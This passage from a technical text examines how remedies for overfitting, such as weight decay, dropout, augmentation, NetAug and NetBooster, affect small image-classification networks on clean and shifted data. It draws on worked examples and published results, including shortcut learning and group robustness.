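These accuracies are a little too high because Brigato and Iocchi used the best test accuracy each run reached during training. In effect, every run had perfectly timed early stopping. The gains from dropout are therefore in addition to any from early stopping.

ResNet-20 shows that parameter count is an incomplete measure of capacity. It has fewer parameters than the largest CNN. Without augmentation, it was less accurate than that CNN with up to 320 images per class but more accurate with 1,280, even when the CNN had dropout. Part of the difference may come from training, since Brigato and Iocchi used a different optimiser for ResNet-20.

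The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a CNN learned to distinguish cats from trucks using only 80 CIFAR-10 training photographs, 40 of each. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Remedy | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three remedies below | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| Data augmentation | 80.6% | 100.0% |
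| None | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| Dropout | 77.9% | 100.0% |
| Weight decay | 75.9% | 94.6% |

The network clearly overfits without a remedy, since it classifies every training image correctly but gets about a fifth of the validation images wrong. Yet two of the three remedies lowered validation accuracy when used alone. Weight decay lowered both training and validation accuracy, and narrowed the gap between them from 21.2 to 18.7 points. Birchfield had used a penalty five times as strong in an earlier exercise with simple drawings, where it helped. A remedy whose strength doesn't suit the task can push a network towards underfitting, even with only 80 images.

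The differences are small and should be read with caution. The table has no measure of spread, and in the book's earlier dropout exercise, which used 12 training drawings, the standard deviation between seeds was 7 to 8 points. The accompanying text reports a modest gain from dropout, but the table shows a loss of 0.9 points. Birchfield explains in the preface that an AI model condensed the book from AI-written course notes, so the numbers are more trustworthy than the commentary.

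In the exercise with drawings, where the task was to distinguish plus signs from circles in noisy 16×16 images, flips and small rotations raised validation accuracy from 72.7% to 95.3%. The same general approach gained only 1.8 points on cats and trucks. Flipping a picture of a cat doesn't add a new cat or a new pose, whereas a rotated plus sign resembles many other plus signs.

With so few photographs, more data helped most. In another of Birchfield's experiments, a CNN trained from scratch on 15 cats and 15 trucks averaged 63.6% test accuracy. A network first trained on 600 photographs to distinguish airplanes from automobiles reached 76.7% after further training on the same 30 images. The 600 photographs included no cats or trucks, so the network probably reused general features, such as edge and texture detectors.

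### Training on a million images

The advice for large datasets is different. When Howard and colleagues introduced MobileNet in 2017, they used less regularisation and data augmentation than for large networks because small ones have less trouble with overfitting. They left out label smoothing and recommended little or no weight decay on the kernels that filter single channels, since those kernels contain so few parameters.

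Later work treated underfitting as the main obstacle. *NetBooster* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that training MobileNetV2 on ImageNet with DropBlock, a relative of dropout that switches off whole patches of a feature map, gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. *NetDistiller* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) cites Cai and colleagues, who similarly found that augmentation and regularisation improved the much larger ResNet-50 but made MobileNetV2-Tiny less accurate.

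Cai and colleagues responded with a training method called NetAug, which does roughly the reverse of dropout. Dropout temporarily removes units from a network that has too many, while NetAug temporarily adds channels to a network that has too few. In outline, its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}(w,v)=\mathcal L(w)+\alpha\,\mathcal L([w,v])$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters of the small network, $v$ for those of the added channels, and $[w,v]$ for the wider network that contains both. $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss on the training labels, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. One training step works as follows:

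1. The method chooses a widened version of the network, which can differ from step to step.
2. The small network classifies the batch alone, which gives $\mathcal L(w)$.
3. The wider network classifies the same batch, which gives $\mathcal L([w,v])$.
4. Back-propagation computes the gradients of both losses, and the shared parameters move according to their sum:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\big(\nabla_w\mathcal L(w)+\alpha\,\nabla_w\mathcal L([w,v])\big)$$

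The added parameters $v$ receive a gradient only from the second term. After training, the engineer discards them and keeps $w$, so the network on the phone is no larger or slower than before. The first term ensures that $w$ still works alone, while the second gives it extra training signal from a network with enough capacity to fit the images better.

Zhang and colleagues compared NetAug with ordinary training on ImageNet, using five network designs, two of them at two widths. A network with the suffix 0.35 has about 35% of the usual number of channels per layer.

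| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | NetAug | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 0.74 million | 61.5% | 62.7% | 1.2 |
| MobileNetV2-Tiny | 0.75 million | 51.7% | 53.3% | 1.6 |
| MobileNetV2-0.35 | 1.7 million | 56.3% | 57.8% | 1.5 |
| ProxylessNAS-0.35 | 1.8 million | 59.1% | 60.8% | 1.7 |
| MobileNetV3-0.35 | 2.2 million | 58.1% | 60.3% | 2.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 69.7% | 70.6% | 0.9 |
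| ProxylessNAS | 4.1 million | 71.2% | 71.9% | 0.7 |

The two largest networks gained the least, as expected if NetAug mainly relieves a shortage of capacity. However, the gains did not shrink steadily with size, since the smallest network, MCUNet, gained less than four larger ones.

NetBooster, the method of Yu and colleagues, adds capacity in depth as well as width. It replaces some layers of the small network with blocks of several layers, trains this larger network, and then merges each block back into one layer. Merging is normally impossible because a block contains non-linear steps that set negative values to zero. NetBooster therefore replaces each of these steps with

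$$y=\max(\alpha x,\;x)$$

and gradually raises the slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 (it has no connection with the $\alpha$ in NetAug). For an input of −2, the output is 0 when $\alpha=0$, −1 when $\alpha=0.5$ and −2 when $\alpha=1$. At that point the step does nothing. Two convolutions with nothing non-linear between them are equivalent to a single convolution, in the same way that multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is equivalent to multiplying by 6. If their kernels are $k_1$ and $k_2$ pixels wide, the merged kernel is $k_1+k_2-1$ pixels wide, so a 1×1 kernel followed by a 3×3 kernel gives a 3×3 kernel.

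With this method, MobileNetV2-Tiny reached 53.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training and 53.0% for NetAug in the same tests. For a half-width MobileNetV2 with 1.95 million parameters, the figures were 62.7%, 61.4% and 62.5%, in the same order. The method clearly improves on ordinary training, but the half-width model's 0.2-point advantage over NetAug means little without repeated runs.

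These results show that underfitting in small networks is partly a problem of optimisation, not just a lack of capacity. The finished MobileNetV2-Tiny has the same layers and the same 0.75 million parameters with either training method, but it is 2.5 points more accurate after NetBooster. The network could therefore represent a better classifier than the one ordinary training found. Common overfitting remedies do not address this problem, and some make the training task harder.

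Even researchers who emphasise underfitting keep some regularisation. In their ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues turned off dropout but kept label smoothing, random crops and flips. The practical question is how much regularisation to use and which kind.

In *ThriftyNets*, Coiffier, Boukli Hacene and Gripon (2020) tested several kinds of data augmentation on an extremely small network with 40,000 parameters, trained on all of CIFAR-10. A ThriftyNet applies a single convolutional layer repeatedly, so making it deeper adds no convolution weights. This one applied its layer 20 times.

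| Augmentation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random crops and flips | 90.64% |
| The same, plus AutoAugment (combinations of image transformations) | 91.00% |
| The same, plus Cutout (blanks out an 8×8 patch) | 90.40% |
| The same, plus CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 88.47% |
| The same, plus mixup (blends two images) | 88.09% |

Coiffier and colleagues concluded that strong augmentation had little or no effect on such a small network. This fits the results for AutoAugment and Cutout, but mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 2.2 points. The larger drop raised the error rate from 9.4% to 11.9%, or about a quarter more mistakes. They suggest that a network with so few parameters has little room to overfit, which is plausible, but confirming it would require the training accuracy for each method.

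A still smaller ThriftyNet, with 20,000 parameters, did benefit from augmentation on SVHN. It reached 97.25% with AutoAugment and Cutout, compared with 96.59% when trained on unaltered images. The digits in SVHN's house numbers are ten fairly simple shapes, so the network may have had spare capacity. The SVHN baseline also had no augmentation, whereas the CIFAR-10 baseline already included crops and flips.

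The ThriftyNet's accuracy was higher than its parameter count alone would have predicted. Two well-known designs, DenseNet and ResNet, reached 87.9% and 86.7% when Coiffier and colleagues shrank them to a comparable number of parameters. The ThriftyNet does better because it uses the same parameters many times, which requires more computation.

All of these accuracies are for clean images. For some shifts, such as newly collected photographs, shifted accuracy closely follows clean accuracy, so a remedy that lowers an underfitting network's accuracy on clean images will usually lower it on shifted ones too. Noise could be an exception, because clean accuracy predicts accuracy on noisy images poorly.

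### Small networks on shifted images

To judge how a remedy affects a small network's robustness, it helps to know how robust small networks are under a common training procedure. Published networks are hard to compare because their developers trained them differently. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Robust ART* by retraining 49 designs on ImageNet for up to 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). All the CNNs used the same optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They also included transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolution in the same way.

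They tested these networks on ImageNet-C and several other datasets. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an existing ResNet-50 had misclassified. ImageNet-P contains sequences of slightly changing images and measures how often the predicted class changes. ImageNet-S contains the ordinary validation images, decoded and resized with different software. This test is relevant to phones and cameras because their software may process images differently from the software that prepared the training set.

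Tang and colleagues found that larger versions of a network were more robust than smaller ones in most families, but not necessarily in MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. The widest versions in these three families exceed 5 million parameters, so the finding covers the upper end of the small networks and a little beyond. None of the five best networks on ImageNet-C was small.

Tang and colleagues conclude that added size cannot improve robustness in some lightweight designs, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports and is partly contradicted by their second experiment. They trained three large networks, one of the MobileNetV3 type and two ResNets, so that smaller networks could be cut out of each, and tested 600 of these smaller networks. Larger ones generally did better on natural distortions, the group of tests that includes ImageNet-C. The MobileNetV3 type also followed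 this pattern on natural distortions, but was an exception on adversarial attacks. For noise, blur and weather, the safest reading is that added size helps small networks less reliably than large ones.

Among the separately trained networks, ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.3% and scored 41.4 on ImageNet-C, where higher is better. MobileNetV3-x1.4, a widened version with more than 5 million parameters, had a clean accuracy of 69.2% and scored 30.2. The ImageNet-C scores appear to be plain average accuracies rather than 100 minus the mCE, because the mCE of 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for another ResNet-50 would give a score of only 23.3. If so, the accuracy gap between the two networks grows from 7.1 points on clean images to 11.2 on corrupted ones.

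Lower clean accuracy explains some of the wider gap. Corruption divided ResNet-50's odds of a correct answer by about 4.6. The same division would leave MobileNetV3 with 33.0% accuracy, about three points above its actual 30.2%. This estimate is weak because it relies on only one reference network. The shared training procedure may also have put MobileNetV3 at a disadvantage, since changing only its optimiser raised both of its scores by several points.

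### Noise and the Tamil characters

On *uTHCD-C*, the 2026 benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, networks with almost the same clean accuracy differ much more. The dataset has 90,950 images of 156 characters by 753 writers. The benchmark applies ten corruptions, including one that thins the pen strokes, at five severities, and uses VGG16 as the reference for mCE. The table lists six of the nine networks, all of which started from parameters trained on ImageNet. Its last three columns are averages over the five severities, and the column for all corruptions is the plain mean of the ten published accuracies.

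| Network | Parameters | Clean | mCE | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 0.50 million | 97.3% | 1.55 | 55.6% | 25.7% | 55.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.81 million | 95.7% | 1.10 | 62.7% | 82.2% | 43.8% |
| MnasNet-0.5 | 1.14 million | 97.1% | 1.85 | 48.6% | 0.8% | 41.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.21 million | 97.8% | 0.91 | 68.6% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
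| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.9 million | 97.8% | 0.75 | 68.8% | 97.3% | 42.0% |
| VGG16 | 134.9 million | 97.0% | 1.00 | 60.0% | 86.1% | 22.9% |

Under Gaussian noise, MnasNet is about as accurate as random guessing among 156 classes (0.6%). ShuffleNet does somewhat better, but its accuracy falls to 4.6% under shot noise. But on blurred characters, both are far more accurate than VGG16, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

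Gaussian and shot noise account for almost all of ShuffleNet's and MnasNet's poor mCE. Without them, the mCE recalculated from average accuracies is about 0.86 for ShuffleNet and 0.97 for MnasNet, both slightly better than VGG16. VGG16 makes few errors on Gaussian noise, so each additional point of error on that noise adds 7.2 points to a network's corruption error, compared with 1.3 points for Gaussian blur.

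As with mCE, size does not explain the results on noise. SqueezeNet, which has fewer parameters than MnasNet, keeps 82.2% accuracy under Gaussian noise, while RegNet, with 5.16 million parameters, falls to 59.3%. EfficientNet-B0 is small by the definition used here, yet its average accuracy on corrupted images nearly matches that of ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is more than six times as large. ConvNeXt-Tiny has the better mCE because it handles noise so well, but EfficientNet-B0 does better on blurred or low-contrast characters.

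The two weakest networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, fell further behind VGG16 when the test characters came from people whose handwriting was absent from training. Their mCE, measured relative to VGG16, averaged 2.15 and 2.65 over three ways of dividing the writers, compared with 1.61 and 2.08 for a single split in which training and test images could share writers. The results varied considerably between the three divisions.

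All nine networks were already trained with several overfitting remedies: weight decay, early stopping, small rotations, flips and colour changes. ShuffleNet and MnasNet reached 97% clean accuracy, so they could gain at most three points on the standard test. Someone tuning the remedies by clean accuracy would not have seen that one of these two networks misclassified almost every noisy character and the other about three quarters of them.

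## Why a smaller generalisation gap may not help on shifted images

A small generalisation gap does not guarantee good results on shifted images, as ShuffleNet and MnasNet showed on noisy Tamil characters. The argument that a remedy for overfitting should also help under shift runs as follows:

1. An overfitted network relies partly on accidental details of its training images.
2. A remedy reduces this reliance, so the generalisation gap narrows.
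3. Training accuracy falls by less than the gap narrows, so clean accuracy rises.
4. The patterns that the network still relies on hold wherever the classes are the same, so shifted accuracy rises too.

Premise 3 is false for many underfitting networks, such as MobileNetV2-Tiny on ImageNet. Premise 4 can be false even when the other three are true. The standard test set can show that a pattern is accidental only if the pattern is missing from the test images. If boats have blue backgrounds in both the training and test images, a network that recognises boats by the blue will do well on both, so tuning a remedy on those test images won't favour networks that ignore the background.

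### Splitting the shifted error

Adding the training error to the two gaps defined earlier gives the error on shifted images:

$$\text{shifted error}=\text{training error}+\text{generalisation gap}+\text{shift degradation}$$

Remedies for overfitting aim to reduce the generalisation gap. They often raise the training error slightly, and they can increase or decrease the shift degradation. A remedy therefore lowers the shifted error only if it reduces the gap by more than it raises the sum of the training error and the shift degradation.

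Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates the same influences. It applies to a classifier $h$ with two classes, chosen from a set $H$ of possible classifiers:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{clean}}(h)+D+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, and $D$ measures the difference between clean and shifted images using the classifiers in $H$. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the clean images and some share of the shifted ones, and $D$ is the largest difference between those shares over all pairs in $H$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of clean and shifted error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

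The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves this lowest sum. On shifted images, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $D$ higher on shifted images than on clean ones, and on clean images they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

A remedy for overfitting can reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{clean}}$, which is the training error plus the generalisation gap. It usually doesn't change $D$ or $\lambda$, because they depend on the images and the whole set $H$, and training only picks one member of $H$. However, shrinking the network makes $H$ smaller, which can lower $D$ but can also raise $\lambda$. Data augmentation changes the training images, which can bring them closer to the shifted ones.

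The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so lowering it does not guarantee a lower error. The error can also change a great deal while the bound hardly changes.

### A worked example with one shortcut

A classifier with two inputs shows how the same remedy can help or harm. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature is $x_1=y+z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The shortcut feature $x_2$ is $+c$ or $-c$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% under shift. A larger $c$ makes the shortcut signal stronger, like a more vivid background in an image.

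The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2\big]+L\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

where $L$ is the strength of a ridge penalty, the linear counterpart of weight decay. The average runs over the whole training distribution, as if there were unlimited training images, so the generalisation gap is exactly zero. Any effect of the penalty on shifted accuracy must come from somewhere else.

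Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$(2+L)\,w_1+0.8c\,w_2=1,\qquad 0.8c\,w_1+(c^2+L)\,w_2=0.8c$$

The 0.8 is 0.9 − 0.1, the average product of the label and the shortcut's sign. Only the relative influence of the two features affects the predictions, and the solution gives it as

$$r=\frac{c\,w_2}{w_1}=\frac{0.8\,c^2(1+L)}{0.36\,c^2+L}$$

The classifier is right with probability $\Phi(1+r)$ when the shortcut's sign matches the label and $\Phi(1-r)$ when it doesn't, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Clean accuracy is therefore $0.9\,\Phi(1+r)+0.1\,\Phi(1-r)$, and shifted accuracy is the unweighted average of the two probabilities.

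| Shortcut strength $c$ | Penalty $L$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $r$ | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.588 | 2.22 | 91.1% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.254 | 0.299 | 1.18 | 93.0% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 2.22 | 91.1% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.198 | 3.40 | 90.1% | 50.4% |

The strength of the shortcut matters only when there is a penalty. Without one, a feature three times as large gets a third of the weight, so the result is the same. The weak shortcut needs a large weight, which the penalty cuts by half, and accuracy on shifted images rises by 15 points. The strong shortcut already has a small weight, which the penalty reduces little. The penalty mainly shrinks the weight on the stable feature instead, and accuracy on shifted images drops almost to chance.

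Among images with the same label, the stable feature has variance 1 and the shortcut has variance $0.36c^2$. The penalty has the same effect on $r$ as adding $L$ to both variances, which weakens the feature with the smaller variance more. This effect reverses at $c=5/3$, where the two variances are equal and the penalty does not change the predictions.

In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, $D$ is about 27 points and $\lambda$ about 28 if $H$ contains all classifiers of this form. The upper limit on the shifted error is then 64.0% without a penalty, 62.1% with the penalty and the weak shortcut, and 65.0% with the penalty and the strong one. The actual errors are 44.5%, 29.2% and 49.6%. The limit changes only as much as the clean error does, so it reflects almost none of the penalty's effect on the shifted error. In all three cases, it is also above 50%, the error rate of guessing.

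### Tuning the penalty by clean loss

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed the same kind of penalty in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, with many inputs and a limited number of training examples. Half of the inputs describe the object, such as a boat, and half describe the background. They measured reliance on the background by replacing the object with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

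Bombari and Mondelli assume that the label depends only on the object, plus random noise, so the background adds no information beyond the object. In their setting, a model trained without a penalty has zero reliance on the background on average, provided there are enough examples to determine all the weights. In the worked example above, the shortcut does add information, because the stable feature is a noisy measurement of the label.

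The penalty creates the model's reliance on the background. Splitting a weight of 1 between two correlated inputs as 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5, so a penalised model shifts some weight from the object to the background. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest clean loss lies in a range where reliance on the background still rises with the penalty. Increasing the penalty from zero to this optimum therefore improves the model on clean data but also makes it rely more on the background. Very large penalties eventually reduce this reliance by shrinking all the weights, which also weakens the useful signal.

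The proof covers only linear models and assumes Gaussian data, object inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, and many more examples than inputs. Bombari and Mondelli extended part of the analysis to networks with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than training examples. Such a network gives nearly the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty, even if the network itself has no penalty. This fits their experiment with a trained two-layer network, which still relied on shortcuts when its penalty was almost zero. The result is less relevant to a small network trained on a million images, because that network has fewer parameters than examples.

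They also tested shortcut strength on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. When they processed the backgrounds so that no single pattern dominated, which is roughly like lowering $c$, a linear model with a fixed penalty relied on the backgrounds less. Its clean loss also rose, because blue water helps to identify boats in CIFAR-10.

### Simple features win

Training can favour a shortcut even without a noticeable penalty. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with an automobile, and the other paired 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly. GoogLeNet, a CNN, reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

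MobileNetV2 and three larger CNNs were trained on 50,000 of these images, then tested with random digits or random photographs swapped in. A score of 1.0 means a network separated the classes perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. With random photographs, all four networks still scored 1.00. With random digits, MobileNetV2 scored 0.53 and the others were just as close to chance, so the networks were not using the vehicles at all.

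Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the best decision boundary needs. In their synthetic data, one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, while each of the others needs six because the classes alternate across seven bands. Fully connected networks relied only on the single-threshold feature, even with 5% or 10% dropout or different weight decay. The tests of dropout and weight decay did not include MobileNetV2, and the dropout was mild.

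A variant of the synthetic data shows that closing the generalisation gap can leave the shortcut in place. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while the banded features still predicted all of them. The best networks from a search over 180 settings had 98–100% training accuracy and 94–95% clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the simple feature was made random. With stronger weight decay than the search allowed, training and clean accuracy were both 95%. The gap had closed because the networks no longer memorised the noise, but they had almost certainly kept using the simple feature, since 95% is the highest accuracy possible from that feature alone.

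Real photographs rarely contain two such cleanly separated features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It remains uncertain how extreme simplicity bias is for MobileNet on ordinary photographs.

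### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

A network that used only the vehicles in those stacked images could have nearly the same clean accuracy as one that used only the digits, so a developer would have little reason to choose between them based on clean accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers with similar clean accuracy. These classifiers can behave very differently under shift.

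They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, as does a rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of people infected at once and the second with about 40%.

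In a real example from genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different set of genetic variants to represent clusters of closely related ones. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135.

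For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with settings that differed only in the random seed. Clean accuracy was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 points, but they report that such copies differ substantially under shift. This is another reason to train a network with several seeds when testing a remedy.

Underspecification is a different problem from the shortcut in the worked example. There, the shortcut improves clean accuracy. A classifier that used only the stable feature would score 84.1% on both clean and shifted data, which is nine points lower on clean data than a classifier that also used the shortcut. In an underspecified problem, a robust classifier may have the same clean accuracy as a fragile one, but a developer needs some shifted images or other knowledge to find the robust one.

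### Strong regularisation and rare groups

The clearest experiment on regularisation and shortcuts is in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It used ResNet-50, which is far above the size limit for a small network, on two datasets. Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the network classifies as blond or dark-haired. Only 1,387 show blond men.

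The label and the shortcut divide each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group that the network classifies least well. It is also the lowest shifted accuracy that changing the groups' proportions can produce, because accuracy on a mixture of groups can't be lower than accuracy on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with standard settings until they fitted the training images. They compared this with using much stronger weight decay (1,000 times the usual value for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds) and with stopping after a small, fixed number of epochs. The last column shows group DRO, a different training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

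| Dataset and setting | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Worst group, test, with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 97.6% | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 86.2% | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 100.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
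| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 91.3% | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, strong weight decay did everything a remedy for overfitting should do. It removed the generalisation gap and raised clean accuracy by a point. The worst-group error rose anyway:

| CelebA, ordinary training | Training error | Generalisation gap | Shift degradation | Worst-group error |
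|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 5.2 | 53.7 | 58.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 4.3 | −0.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |

The rise of 3.3 points could be due to chance, since a rare group may have few test images. The fall on Waterbirds, from 60.0% to 21.3%, is much too large to be due to chance.

With standard settings, the network classified all its worst-group training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but did not generalise well from them. Strong weight decay kept it from fitting every training image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and getting all 56 of those birds wrong would lower average training accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the network lost much of its accuracy on this rare group. On CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy within the worst group shrank from 58.8 to 2.6 points, mostly because the training accuracy fell sharply.

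Combined with group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.1% to 86.7%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5%. The penalty prevented memorisation, and the group DRO objective kept the network from fitting the other groups at the rare group's expense. However, the method requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance and label the groups in the training data.

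A small network that underfits may resemble the penalised ResNet-50 even without a penalty, because ordinary training may leave most of its errors in rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this on small networks.

### When clean gains carry over

Defenders of the original argument can reply that where accuracy-on-the-line holds, a remedy that raises clean accuracy should also raise shifted accuracy, whatever features the network uses. Miller and colleagues' results on weight decay and early stopping support this for newly collected photographs and added fog. For shifts like these, their results are more relevant than those from an artificial dataset with a planted shortcut.

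The reply does not apply to shifts where clean and shifted accuracy are only weakly related, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. It also fails for the rare groups in CelebA, where strong weight decay moved clean and worst-group accuracy in opposite directions.

The worked example contains both cases. With the weak shortcut, raising the penalty from 0 to about 1.35 increases clean accuracy from 91.1% to its maximum of 93.0% and shifted accuracy from 55.5% to 72.1%. Up to that point, tuning for clean accuracy also makes the classifier more robust. Reducing the shortcut's influence further lowers clean accuracy, so a developer who tunes for clean accuracy stops there, although a classifier without the shortcut would reach 84.1% on the shifted data.

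## Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and early stopping

How a remedy affects performance on shifted images depends partly on what it changes in the network. Weight decay and early stopping limit how far the parameters move, while dropout and batch normalisation alter the values that pass between layers. Weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimisation favour parameters that still work well when changed slightly.

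### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so each training step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta g_t$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.0005, weight decay shrinks each parameter by 0.005% at every step. If a parameter no longer helps to lower the loss, it halves in about 13,900 steps, or 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. A parameter that many training images depend on stays large because the gradient keeps restoring it.

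The popular optimiser Adam needs a different version. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, so that all parameters move at similar speeds. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides the penalty too. Take two parameters that both equal 1, with typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, and a decay of 0.0001. Adam shrinks one by about $0.001\eta$ per step and the other by about $0.1\eta$, a hundred times as much. AdamW avoids this by keeping the decay separate:

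$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both parameters in the example now shrink by the same amount.

There is a theoretical reason to expect weight decay to help with noisy images. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, cite a result by Christopher Bishop that relates it to training on noisy examples. For a linear model with squared loss, the relation is exact. If $\delta$ is pixel noise with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$, the average loss is

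$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w^\top(x+\delta))^2\big]=(y-w^\top x)^2+\nu^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term is a weight-decay penalty. For a convolutional network $f$ and small noise, the corresponding term is roughly $\nu^2\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$, which penalises the sensitivity of the output to the pixels. Weight decay reduces this sensitivity only indirectly, by shrinking the parameters of every layer. Batch normalisation further weakens the link between weight size and sensitivity because it rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, so halving that layer's weights changes neither the normalised outputs nor their sensitivity to noise.

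Weight decay has given mixed results for small networks on clean images. It lowered accuracy in Birchfield's experiment with 80 photographs of cats and trucks, and Howard and colleagues advised using little or none on MobileNet's single-channel kernels. Miller and colleagues found that when they changed the weight decay in ResNets, clean and shifted accuracy changed together, following the usual linear trend. However, they tested this on newly collected photographs and images with fog, not on noise.

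### Dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output $h_i$ to zero with probability $p$ and enlarges the outputs that remain:

$$\tilde h_i=\frac{m_i\,h_i}{1-p},\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With dropout at $p=0.5$, an output of 0.8 becomes either 0 or 1.6, so its average is still 0.8. After training, the network uses all its units without enlarging their outputs.

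Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up the inputs $w_ih_i$. Dropout gives this sum a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

With dropout at $p=0.5$, a single input that contributes 1.0 gives a variance of 1.0, while ten inputs that contribute 0.1 each give the same sum with a variance of only 0.1. Training therefore favours networks that spread their evidence over many units.

Dropout removes units independently, whereas fog or blur changes thousands of them at once in related ways, so learning to rely on many units may not help a network cope with these corruptions. In convolutional layers, neighbouring values also carry much the same information, so the network can easily replace a single value that dropout removes.

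Dropout reduces the network's capacity during training. A dense layer of 128 units with $p=0.5$ uses about 64 of them at each step. Dropout still helped the small CNNs that Brigato and Iocchi trained on a reduced CIFAR-10, but the related method DropBlock made MobileNetV2 less accurate on ImageNet.

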